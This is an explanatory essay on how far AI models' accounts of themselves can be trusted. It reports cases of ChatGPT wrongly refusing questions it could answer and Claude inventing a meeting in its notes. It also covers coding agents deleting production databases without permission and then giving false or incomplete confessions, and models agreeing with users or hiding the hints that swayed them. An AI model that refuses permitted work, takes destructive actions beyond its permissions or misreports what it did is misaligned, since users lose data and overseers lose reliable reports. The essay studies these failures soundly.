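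That exchange suggests that the ability existed but doesn't prove it, because the user moved on without getting a pH from the model. Other early users produced better evidence. ChatGPT's reply to one of them was that it had no knowledge of bees, but it later gave the same user a good answer about how often a bee's wings beat.

Another user asked ChatGPT, "Can you lie or tell me who the first US president is?" On the first attempt, it said it couldn't answer historical questions, and then refused every one the user asked directly. On the second attempt, it made a narrower denial and refused only the original question. These replies probably came from training, in which OpenAI had taught the model to describe itself as a language model with limited knowledge. The model applied that description far too widely.

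The first denial stayed in the context and probably caused the refusals that followed. A user who doubted the denial and asked two or three more questions in the same chat would have seen ChatGPT fail each time and wrongly concluded that the denial was true. The bookkeeper would have the same problem if she uploaded another photograph in Friday's chat instead of starting a new chat.

### Models that mistake their own identity

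A model can also be wrong about which model it is. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, often introduced itself as ChatGPT. In a test TechCrunch reported that month, the model claimed to be ChatGPT in five of eight attempts and gave its own name in the other three. The web contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT, and a model trained on enough of it can learn to introduce itself as ChatGPT. A user who takes such an answer literally might conclude that the provider has secretly switched models.

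Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an experiment with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The system prompt described the model as "a digital agent", but on April 1, 2025, it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security staff.

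The model's notes then described a meeting that never took place. According to the notes, security staff there said that someone had modified the model to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. The model gave employees this explanation and stopped claiming to be human. Anthropic still does not know what triggered the confusion.

This is the clearest case here of a model inventing a modification to account for its own odd behaviour. It also shows why notes that a model writes about itself need the same checks as its replies. The shop's full history was too long for the context, so the model saved information in notes. A later request could have loaded the note about the meeting along with real sales figures, with nothing to mark it as invented.

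### How the question shapes the answer

Lemkin's question already stated that the agent had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, so the agent's agreement added no information. The number of lost records and the claim about the rollback were new, so those were the parts worth checking.

Questions can also suggest a kind of cause. After Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations in May 2025, xAI blamed an unauthorised change. The AI expert David Caswell asked Grok who might have altered its system prompt, and Grok named Musk as the "most likely" culprit, according to AFP. Caswell had asked for a person, and Musk is the person most text about xAI mentions. "Most likely" correctly marked the answer as a guess, but a headline or screenshot can easily omit those words.

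Accusing a model of a mistake adds pressure on it to agree. Anthropic has speculated that training as a helpful assistant made the model running its shop too willing to grant customers' requests. When an employee questioned offering a staff discount in a shop where almost every customer was staff, the model called this an excellent point and later announced that it would abolish discount codes. It went back to offering them within days, so its agreement predicted very little about what it would do. In the AI Weirdness test, ChatGPT even apologised for recommending a giraffe as chief executive in a conversation that had never happened.

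Earlier apologies can have a similar effect. Gil reports in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that Replit's agent apologised to Lemkin for being lazy and deceptive the day before the deletion. Lemkin also had it write an apology email, which he said contained lies or half-truths. If any of this was still in the context on the day of the deletion, the model was continuing a conversation in which it had already apologised for misconduct, so another sweeping confession was likely whatever had caused the new failure.

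The bookkeeper could test for this by asking "Why did you lose the ability to read images?" in several new conversations and "Why have you always been able to read images?" in several others. If the assistant accepts both premises and explains each, its explanations reflect her wording, and she can't learn anything about its history from them.

### Why a confession is weak evidence

People tend to believe a confession because an innocent person usually has a lot to lose by making one. A model doesn't risk a job or reputation when it apologises, and an apology often ends the argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accused model admits fault 95 times in 100 when it is at fault and 90 times in 100 when it isn't. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, an admission raises the chance that it was at fault from 50 to 51 per cent, while a denial lowers it to 33 per cent.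 The denial is therefore more informative in this example.

Models sometimes admit to mistakes they haven't made. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to admit its mistakes, and *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that in hallucination tests it falsely admitted to hallucinating 11 per cent of the time and correctly admitted to it 39.2 per cent of the time.

Confessions are often accurate about what the model did. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on April 24, 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The company's founder, Jer Crane, said the agent was using the coding tool Cursor and deleted them with a single command in nine seconds.

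Raj quotes much of the agent's long written confession in *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*. The agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything, which Crane could check in the conversation. It wrote that it had not read the documentation of Railway, the company that hosted the data, which a log of its actions would show. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a staging volume, which is storage used for testing. This might be accurate if its reasoning from before the deletion was still in the context. If Cursor had dropped that reasoning, the agent was guessing afterwards at what it had thought, in a way that fit the result.

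The agent also called the deletion of a database volume irreversible. The Replit case is a good reason to try the backups and ask the hosting company before accepting such a claim from an agent.

According to Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026), Claude Opus 5 reported in July 2026 that it had destroyed a developer's database and was to blame. The model had confused the production environment with the test environment, and backups restored only part of the data, so its report of the destruction was essentially right. Its account of who was to blame is less complete. Antipov presents the incident as a lesson in the dangers of unlimited access rights, which people had granted. A developer who accepts "I am to blame" as the full explanation may leave those rights in place.

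The same caution applies to the words a model uses for its motives. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that an agent deleted the professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, then began its apology with "You're right to be angry" and blamed its own carelessness. The missing files confirm the deletion but not its cause. "Carelessness" could refer to a misread instruction, a faulty command or a confusing folder name, and each needs a different fix.

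### How these cases reached the public

These cases show that self-reports can fail, and some of the ways they fail, but not how often, because people are more likely to publicise failures than correct answers. Lemkin and Crane had large losses to report, and Grok's answers involved Musk and the war in Gaza, but hardly anyone posts a screenshot of an agent correctly saying that a backup exists. If agents answered a million questions about their own mistakes in a month and got 99.9 per cent of them right, they would still give a thousand wrong answers, enough for years of news stories.

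Outsiders don't have the full logs from Replit or the ChatGPT memory case, and the best confirmation of the Replit deletion comes from the company itself. The early ChatGPT exchanges involve a model several generations old, so today's models may deny their abilities less often.

The reported cases also leave out errors that users couldn't detect. Lemkin discovered a false claim about a rollback by running the rollback and seeing his data return. Users have no similar test for explanations such as "I panicked" or "an update loosened my filters", so when a model gives the wrong cause for a real failure, they may accept it and never find out.

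## Claude's analysis of its own session logs in 2026

In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to explain why Claude Code seemed to have got worse. A user gave it two months of session records, and it counted what had changed in them. Readers can check many of those counts, unlike an explanation such as "I panicked". The main counts are better supported than Claude's explanation of them.

### Whose sessions they were

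On April 2, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, reported a problem with Claude Code on GitHub as issue 42796. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, she complained that the February updates had made the program unusable for complex engineering. She posted as "stellaraccident", and PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that a LinkedIn post tied the account to her.

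InfoQ (2026) called the analysis in the issue Laurenzo's independent audit, and TechRadar attributed it to her employer. But the sessions seem to have belonged to Ben Vanik, who works with her on IREE, an open-source compiler for AI programs. Vanik published the report himself as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) and said Claude had produced it from "my extensive data". A closing note by Claude credits "Ben" with building the tools for the analysis.

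The issue evidently contained the same report. In the Hacker News discussion *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, one commenter quotes Claude's note from it. Another commenter, noxa, claims to be the report's author and links to a script on Vanik's page, so noxa is probably Vanik.

The numbers therefore describe one very heavy user's work. Laurenzo said every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences, but she called these "experiences/anecdotes", and the report has no figures for them.

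### What Claude counted

For each session, Claude Code saves a file on the user's computer with the prompts, Claude's replies and its tool calls, such as commands to read or edit a file. Claude analysed 6,852 of these files from four projects, covering January 30 to April 1. The files contained 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning.

A careful programmer usually reads a file, and any files that depend on it, before changing it. Claude compared how often it had read files with how often it had edited them, and checked whether it had recently read each file it edited. The last row of this table is calculated from the report's percentages.

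| | January 30 to February 12 | February 13 to March 7 | March 8 to 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Total edits, approximately | 1,160 | 14,400 | 14,900 |

Claude also rewrote whole files more often instead of changing a few lines. These rewrites made up 4.9 per cent of its changes in the first period and 10.0 per cent in the last.

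These differences are large, and the most important ones don't depend on anyone's opinion of the code, but the baseline is small. The first period lasted two weeks and contained about 1,160 edits, or 83 a day, compared with more than 600 a day in the second. Vanik had lost most of his January logs, so he couldn't check whether early February was typical of his earlier work. He remembered January as good, but the analysis was supposed to rely on logs instead of memory.

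The counts also measure Claude's habits rather than the quality of its code. Editing without reading often leads to mistakes, and the report describes some, including new code inserted between a comment and the function it explained. But an agent that already has the relevant code in its context may not need to read the file again. Claude didn't define "recently", so readers can't tell how many of the 33.7 per cent were careless.

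### Measuring reasoning after Anthropic hid it

On March 5, Claude Code began leaving the text of Claude's reasoning out of the session files, and by March 12 the text was missing from all new reasoning blocks. Each block still had a signature, an unreadable string of characters, and Claude used the signature's length to estimate how long the missing text was.

Claude had both the signature and the text for 7,146 blocks. Longer texts had longer signatures, with a correlation of 0.971, where 1 would mean the points lay exactly on a straight line. The figures in the report imply that Claude then divided each signature's length by about 2.65. For example, a signature of 1,560 characters gave an estimate of 589 characters of reasoning.

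Claude didn't explain why the signature should indicate the length of the reasoning. A fixed-length code couldn't, so the signature probably contains the reasoning in encrypted form. The estimate for hidden blocks also assumes that Anthropic kept the same format when it started hiding the text. Even the visible text may have been a summary, because Anthropic says that hiding it means the company doesn't have to produce summaries. If so, Claude estimated the length of a summary, not of the reasoning.

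By this method, the median block was about 2,200 characters long from January 30 to February 8, 720 in late February, 560 on March 1–5, and 600 after March 12. Claude could have measured the first and largest fall without signatures by counting characters directly, because the text was still visible throughout February.

A shorter median block doesn't necessarily mean less reasoning in total, because the model might reason more often in shorter blocks. It might also skip reasoning on some turns, and the median would leave those turns out. The files contain about 13 tool calls for every block of reasoning, so what happened between blocks matters a good deal.

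### Anthropic's reply

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, answered the issue on April 6 and copied his reply to Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. He wrote that hiding the reasoning was "a UI-only change", meaning it affected the display but not how much the model reasoned. He added that when Claude finds no reasoning in the logs, it "may not realize that the thinking is still there".

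That remark is fair to only parts of the report. Claude had used the signatures to estimate the amount of hidden reasoning, and found slightly more of it after March 12 than in early March, which supports Cherny. Yet Claude opened the report by writing that the hiding of reasoning "correlates precisely" with the loss of quality. Further down, it wrote more carefully that the reasoning had already become shorter and that hiding it only stopped users from noticing. On Hacker News, noxa went further and wrote that Anthropic had hidden the reasoning to conceal a cut, but the logs could not show the company's intention.

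Cherny named two changes that could have shortened the reasoning. On February 9, when Anthropic launched Opus 4.6, it made adaptive thinking the default, so the model decides how long to reason instead of working within a fixed budget. In early March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to medium. This table compares the weekly figures in the report with the dates of these and other changes.

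| Week beginning | Reads per edit | Changes by Anthropic that week |
|---|---|---|
| January 26 (from January 30) | 21.8 | |
| February 2 | 6.3 | |
| February 9 | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default |
| February 16 | 2.8 | |
| February 23 | 3.2 | |
| March 2 | 2.5 | Default effort lowered; hiding of reasoning begins |
| March 9 | 2.2 | Hiding of reasoning complete |
| March 16 | 1.7 | |
| March 23 | 2.0 | Bug begins to delete earlier reasoning |
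| March 30 | 1.6 | |

The ratio more than halved between the first and third weeks of February, before any reasoning was hidden, and fell only from 2.5 to 2.2 as hidden reasoning became more common. Edits to files not recently read follow the same pattern. About two thirds of their rise had happened by the middle period, and reasoning was hidden during only the last three days of that period.

### What happened in February

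The three causes that Anthropic confirmed later that month date from March 4, March 26 and April 16, so none of them can explain a decline in February, and the last came after Vanik's logs end. Fortune (2026) connected the complaints to the lower default effort, which makes sense for people who noticed a change in March. But that change came more than two weeks too late to explain the decline in Vanik's sessions, and noxa says he was running at maximum effort anyway. According to VibeCodeHQ, Laurenzo also wrote that no combination of effort settings had fixed the problem in her team's tests.

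Adaptive thinking fits the dates better. Anthropic doesn't mention it in its account of the three causes, but Cherny found a problem with it when he read five transcripts from another user, whose sessions were set to high effort throughout. He later replied that the turns on which Claude had invented details, such as a version number, "had zero reasoning emitted", while turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off while Anthropic investigated.

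The user did, and soon reported similarly poor results. Another Hacker News user set the effort to maximum, turned adaptive thinking off, and thought Claude was as good as before March. Neither ran a controlled test. Vanik says he got poor results with adaptive thinking disabled, but not whether he disabled it before February 9 or only after he noticed a problem. If he disabled it only after, adaptive thinking could still have caused the February decline.

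The model may also have changed. Claude's baseline for the length of reasoning ends on February 8, and Cherny dates the change that came with Opus 4.6 to February 9. Some or all of the "good" sessions may therefore have run on an earlier model. The report does not split its counts by model version, though Claude could have done so. When Opus 4.6 wrote in its closing note that it could see its own reads per edit falling, it may have been comparing its work with an earlier model's.

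Anthropic's denials aren't conclusive either. VibeCodeHQ reports that Cherny confirmed he knew of no internal changes that could have caused the decline. Anthropic later found the bug that had been deleting reasoning since March 26, so his knowledge at the time was incomplete. Another commenter pointed to Marginlab's daily tracker, which showed no problem. But the tracker runs separate benchmark tasks and might miss a fault that appears in long sessions on a large project.

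### Changes in how Vanik worked

Vanik changed how he worked during the same two months. According to the report, he ran one to three sessions at a time in February, then five to ten or more across ten projects in early March. His busiest day was March 7, and he dated the collapse in quality to March 8. A person supervising ten agents will see far more failures than a person supervising two, even if each agent fails at the same rate, and will have less time to guide each one. He typed about as many prompts in March as in February, so each session may have had less direction.

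The agents also started more subagents, which do research or review code for the main agent. Subagents made about 26 per cent of the requests in March. If a subagent read a file and passed on what it found, and the main agent then edited the file, Claude might have counted an edit without a read. The report doesn't explain how Claude handled such cases.

Running sessions in parallel can't easily explain the whole decline in reads per edit. According to the report, Vanik began running more sessions at once after the ratio had already halved, and it stayed low after he cut back on March 8. However, edits per day rose more than sevenfold between the first period and the second, so his work was also changing before March.

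The code had also changed, as Vanik's agents had merged 191,000 lines in one weekend during the good period. A commenter on Hacker News suspected that this had left a tangle no model could maintain, and was amused that the report hadn't considered it. The type of work could matter even if the code was excellent. An agent reads much more and edits much less when exploring an unfamiliar project than when fixing bugs in code written last week. The read-to-edit ratio of 21.8 in the last days of January looks more like exploration than a normal standard of care.

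### A detector made from the failures it counted

The report's most striking result is a count of 173 "violations" after March 8 and none before. The count comes from a script Vanik wrote, which checks Claude's message whenever Claude tries to stop working. If the message contains a listed phrase, such as "should I continue" or "good stopping point", the script sends Claude a reprimand and makes it carry on.

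Vanik added each phrase to the script after an incident in which Claude had used it. According to the report, the script wasn't needed during the good period, so it probably didn't exist then to catch anything. Claude may have searched the February logs for the same phrases afterwards, but the comparison would still favour February, because the phrases came from March's failures. If Claude had used different words to avoid work in February, the script would have missed them.

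Some matches are false positives. "Existing bug" is on the list, so it counts as a violation when Claude correctly reports that a bug was there before it started. "Getting long" also matches "getting longer". Once the script was running, it also changed the sessions Claude was measuring, by inserting reprimands and preventing the agent from stopping.

The count of user interruptions has a similar weakness, because Vanik went back to supervising single sessions closely after March 8, and someone who watches an agent closely will interrupt it more. Claude also counted its own admissions of poor work, such as "I rushed this and it shows". It called them unprompted, but in the same sentence wrote that they came after the user had pointed out the mistake, so more corrections lead to more admissions whatever the quality of the work.

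Vanik expected to find a decline. He introduced the report by calling March "a complete and utter loss" and joking that any errors in it were due to Anthropic not letting Claude think. The report also counts his own language, including a 642 per cent increase in his use of the word "simplest", a figure that VibeCodeHQ repeated. The rates given imply that he used it about 4 times before March 8 and 19 times afterwards. Another Hacker News user searched his own logs and found that he was swearing about twice as often per message, which he wrote meant that either the model or his patience had degraded.

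In the report's favour, Claude calculated some of the figures for user prompts before it looked at the length of the reasoning, so it can't have chosen those to fit the theory. But Vanik didn't publish his instructions to Claude, which would show whether he asked what had changed or asked for proof that Claude had got worse.

### Checking Claude's arithmetic

Several of the report's conclusions are inconsistent with its own figures. Claude reported 173 violations in total, but its breakdown by type adds up to 149 and its breakdown by day to 176. These errors hardly matter, but two others affect what Claude inferred.

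Claude wrote that requests to the model rose 80-fold between February and March, from 1,498 to 119,341, and blamed much of the rise on agents that had to redo bad work. But it also counted 5,608 user prompts in February, and each prompt normally needs at least one request. The edit counts also imply about 16,000 tool calls by February 12 alone. The February figure must therefore be missing most of the requests, so nobody can use it to calculate how much work the decline wasted.

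Claude also concluded that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy. Before the reasoning was hidden, the median signature was 2.6 times as long in the highest hour of the day as in the lowest. Afterwards, it was 8.8 times as long, but that figure comes from 1 a.m., an hour with only 13 blocks. Without the two hours that had 50 blocks or fewer, the ratio after the change is also 2.6 (2,616 ÷ 988), so by this measure the apparent sign of rationing disappears. On Hacker News, noxa nevertheless stated as fact that Anthropic had made reasoning vary with load.

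### Reading a log and recalling a reason

Suppose Claude edits a file without reading it, and the user asks why. Claude may answer that it was rushing, which could be confabulation. If the user instead asks Claude to search the logs, it can report that it had not opened the file that day, and that the share of edits it made without reading the file first rose from 6 per cent in early February to 34 per cent by mid-March. Anyone with the log files can repeat the count and find mistakes in it, as with the missing requests.

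The logs also gave Opus 4.6 a record of what an agent did in February. It didn't matter that the record was partly the model's own, because a short program using the same definitions would have produced the same numbers.

Claude acknowledged the limit in its closing note: "I cannot tell from the inside whether I am thinking deeply or not." This is also a self-report, and Claude wrote it at the end of a document arguing that it had lost the ability to reason deeply. It might have written the same sentence with its reasoning intact. The sentence isn't evidence that Claude had less reasoning available, or that no model could detect such a change. Claude ended the note by pleading with Anthropic to give back its ability to think, which assumed a cause that it had not established from the logs.

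The counts are still useful for deciding what to test. They show the largest change in the first half of February, weeks before the date in the report's headline claim. Vanik could have rerun saved tasks from early February with adaptive thinking on and off, and on the previous model while Anthropic still offered it.

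## Experiments that compare what models say about themselves with what they do

Nobody could check Claude's statement that it couldn't tell how deeply it was thinking, though anyone with Vanik's files could repeat its counts. Researchers can check some statements of this kind by setting up a test in advance. They can plant a hint in a question and see whether the model mentions it, or ask a model to predict its own answer and then compare the prediction with the answer it gives. Most of these experiments use only a model's inputs and outputs.

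### "Why did you answer that?"

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues put biasing cues into prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues swayed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their step-by-step explanations, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, using six kinds of hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

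Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with published weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. If the model switched to that wrong answer, Young counted the hint as the cause. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning had acknowledged the hint. Across the five text hints, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models didn't acknowledge hints noticeably more often than smaller ones.

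| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The hint in the first row told the model, "In a previous conversation, you answered this exact question", and gave the wrong option as its earlier answer. The model had no record of such a conversation, but the claim still changed about 11 per cent of answers. In almost two thirds of those cases, the model didn't mention the claim in its reasoning. People who complain about a lost ability usually make the same kind of claim when they tell the model what it did earlier. Such a claim may change what the model says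 without the model mentioning it in its explanation.

These percentages are rough. Young ran each question only once without a hint, and reasoning models can change their answers from one run to the next even at a temperature of zero. Some models will therefore have switched to the hinted answer by chance, in which case the hint had no influence for them to acknowledge. These chance switches matter most for the hint about an earlier answer, because it changed the fewest answers. The percentages also depend on how the cases are judged. Another method of classifying the same cases gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent, and for Qwen3.5-27B it gave 98.9 per cent instead of 68.3.

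DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's test. Young suggests that this test had more explicit hints and more lenient judging, but also that the provider may have updated the model between the two tests. Researchers can't always rule out such updates when they are unannounced.

By a cruder keyword count, 87.5 per cent of reasoning traces acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young calls this suppression, but the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so there was little reason to discuss the hint in a short reply. The gap still matters for users, who often see only the answer, and for the model's later explanations if the harness drops the reasoning.

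### Checking an explanation by editing the prompt

Hint experiments examine what a model writes while it answers, not the reasons it gives when a user asks afterwards. They also rely on artificial cues. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, instead looked for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts and tested possible causes by editing the prompts.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B described a function that picks a random number. In 26 of 30 attempts, it wrote that the function would return values from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When the researchers' software renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. If Gemma had said it made the error because the arithmetic was hard, the explanation would have sounded reasonable but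 failed this test, because renaming the inputs didn't change the arithmetic.

In another case, which could easily have happened to the bookkeeper, a model invented a file name so that it could call a tool. It did this because the system prompt told it to reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. A user who saw only the invented name would probably have blamed the model's abilities, although the model could recognise the problem and the prompt had discouraged it from saying so.

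An AI agent ran between 5 and 15 edits for each behaviour, at a cost of about one or two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues then showed models their own transcripts and asked whether a particular edit would change what they had done. Training on such questions made the models substantially better at answering new ones, including questions based on prompts from a different source. It also helped with planted hints, which the training had not included. This is progress over an earlier training method, which had raised scores by 35 percentage points on hint tests but by only 2 on more general questions.

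A user who asks "why?", however, needs the model to come up with the cause itself rather than answer yes or no. Training models to write open explanations gave weaker, mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues also don't claim that the trained models introspect. A model could learn from thousands of examples that parameter names often mislead models like it, and apply that to its own transcript as an outsider would. Reading a model's internal values wasn't an easy alternative either, since three tools for doing so gave another AI no advantage in predicting the effect of the edits.

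Similarly, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) compares a model's prediction of whether an edit to the prompt will change its answer with the answer it gives to the edited prompt.

Explanations can be useful even if they are incomplete. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), five other models tried to predict the behaviour of Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model. They were right 65.7 per cent of the time without its explanations and 69.5 per cent with them, so the explanations removed about 11 per cent of their errors. This is modest evidence in favour of self-report. It would support using explanations as a source of ideas to test, but a user who acted on one without testing it would still often be wrong.

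### "What would you do?"

Predictions are easier to check than explanations, because researchers can run the model and see what it does. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about answers they hadn't yet given. For example, a model might be asked what the second letter of its answer would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". The models had to predict without writing out any reasoning.

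At first, the models were poor at predicting their own behaviour, doing about as well as if they had guessed the most common answer to each type of question. The researchers then trained each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompts left out of the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

A model might score well after such training only because it has learned the patterns in the examples. The researchers therefore trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. If learning the patterns were enough, the second model should have done as well as the first.

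| Whose behaviour | Predicted by the model itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Although GPT-4o was generally more capable than Llama, it predicted Llama's behaviour much less accurately than Llama did. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap, and its accuracy levelled off at about 35 per cent. Binder and colleagues concluded that the models had some access to information about themselves that another model lacked.

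Their next experiment comes close to a silent update. They took the version of GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by training it further on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. This training contained no questions about the model itself. The changed model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time.

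A model with this ability could describe how it behaves now, even after an update, but its account of what it did before would be unreliable.

The advantage also disappeared on harder questions. Models couldn't reliably predict the length of their own response or the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama had no advantage in predicting whether it would give in to hints or to a question such as "Are you sure?", a situation that comes up whenever a user disputes an answer. It was right 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama, was right 76.5 per cent.

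Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by simulating its answer internally and then reading off the detail it was asked about. This would explain why self-prediction works for a single word and fails for a film review. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that tests of this kind measure a model's stable tendencies, not the computation behind one particular answer, which is what the bookkeeper wants to know about the spreadsheet.

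### Why the second model has to be similar

A woman may predict her own restaurant order better than a stranger can because she knows her own mind. But her identical twin would probably beat the stranger too, because the twins have similar tastes. To show that she has special access to her own preferences, the woman has to predict her order better than her twin can.

Llama and GPT-4o were trained on different data and behave differently, so Llama could be better than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's behavior even without any access to its own internal state. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) therefore compared models with others that were almost identical in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*.

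They tested 21 models with published weights on pairs of sentences, such as one that is grammatical and one that isn't. They measured each model's preference directly as

preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the sentence. Then they asked the model in words which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. If a model can introspect on its preferences, its stated judgements should match its own probabilities more closely than they match those of a near twin. Some of the twins were versions of the same model that had started training from different random numbers.

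The researchers found no special link between a model's stated judgements and its own probabilities. The judgements matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of very different ones, but they matched the model's own no better than similarity alone would predict. Even within one model, the correlation between judgements and probabilities was weak, never above 0.25. A second experiment, in which models chose the better next word, gave the same result.

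The models could nevertheless judge grammar well, both in their written answers and as measured by the probabilities they assigned. So a fluent, correct answer about language didn't show that the answer was based on the model's own preferences.

Binder's and Song's results conflict less than they seem to. Binder's models could hardly predict themselves until the researchers trained them to, and Song's models had no such training. Song and colleagues also couldn't test most commercial models, because their probabilities aren't fully available, and they note that larger, closed models might do better. It is still uncertain how much of the advantage Binder's models had in predicting themselves would remain if they were compared with nearly identical models.

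In the introspection tests that *Can LLMs Introspect?* examined, even a basic statistical classifier working from the input text did as well as the model itself.

### Knowledge of AI assistants in general

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked whether a model's self-descriptions are about that model in particular. They used nine existing tests of behaviours including giving in to a user's objections, lying under pressure and answering questions correctly. They tested six smaller models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), and ran the frontier models with and without reasoning.

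Each test contained many situations, and the researchers measured how often a model behaved in a certain way in each. They then asked the model to predict its own rates and those of "capable AI agents in general". The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 0 means the predictions don't follow the model's behaviour at all. The last column covers only the test of capability, which measured how well models did in different subjects.

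| Source of the prediction | All nine tests | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model on AI in general, from a description | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model on AI in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models on themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
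| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Models' self-reports were almost useless when the models saw only a description. Seeing the exact questions helped, but it helped just as much when models answered about AI in general instead of themselves. Other models' results were a better guide to where a model was likely to fail than its own self-report. The frontier models were no better than the small ones at identifying which tendencies were their own.

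Models mostly find the same subjects hard, so there was little to know about any one model's capability in particular. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation in capability was specific to the model. A statement such as "I sometimes misread blurred figures" may therefore be correct but apply equally to any other model. It doesn't help a user whose assistant has suddenly become worse than comparable ones.

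Models consistently reported less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about a generic AI agent. When given a description of abandoning a correct answer under pressure and asked how often they do this, they almost always denied doing it. If a user suspects that an assistant merely gave in to an objection, the assistant's denial is therefore not reliable evidence that it didn't.

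The researchers also gave models records of their own behaviour in other situations. This raised the correlation to 0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when it read the same records as an outsider. The model that had produced the records was no better at interpreting them, which is one reason to give Vanik's logs to another model before accepting Claude's explanation of them.

Training a model on its own records improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the model's behaviour, so the trained model's predictions partly described how it behaved before training. In Binder's experiment, though, predictions mostly matched the new behaviour. After a real update, a user wouldn't know which version the assistant was describing.

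*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) asked models whether they would find a question difficult and whether they would refuse to answer it. The models generally did badly, and larger or more capable ones weren't consistently better. So if an assistant says it will accept the next photograph, that is only weak evidence that it will.

### "How well did you do?"

A model might judge its performance better after a task than before, because it then has its own work in front of it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested this on people and four chatbots, as Bittel describes in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*. Participants estimated their scores before and after each of several tasks, which included answering trivia questions, predicting American football games and Oscar winners, and guessing what a drawing showed.

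Both people and chatbots expected to do better than they did. Afterwards, people lowered their estimates somewhat, while the chatbots if anything became more confident. Google's Gemini had the worst result. It expected to recognise about 10 of 20 drawings, recognised fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had recognised 14.4. ChatGPT-4 recognised 12.5 in the same game, about as many as people did.

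Gemini could hardly read the pictures, but it reported afterwards that it had read most of them. The study's data were collected over two years, so some of the models are now old, but the chatbots stayed overconfident through several updates.

Coding agents show a similar problem. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22 per cent of the time predicted a 77 per cent success rate. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, even though the agents had less information beforehand. The differences weren't always statistically significant.

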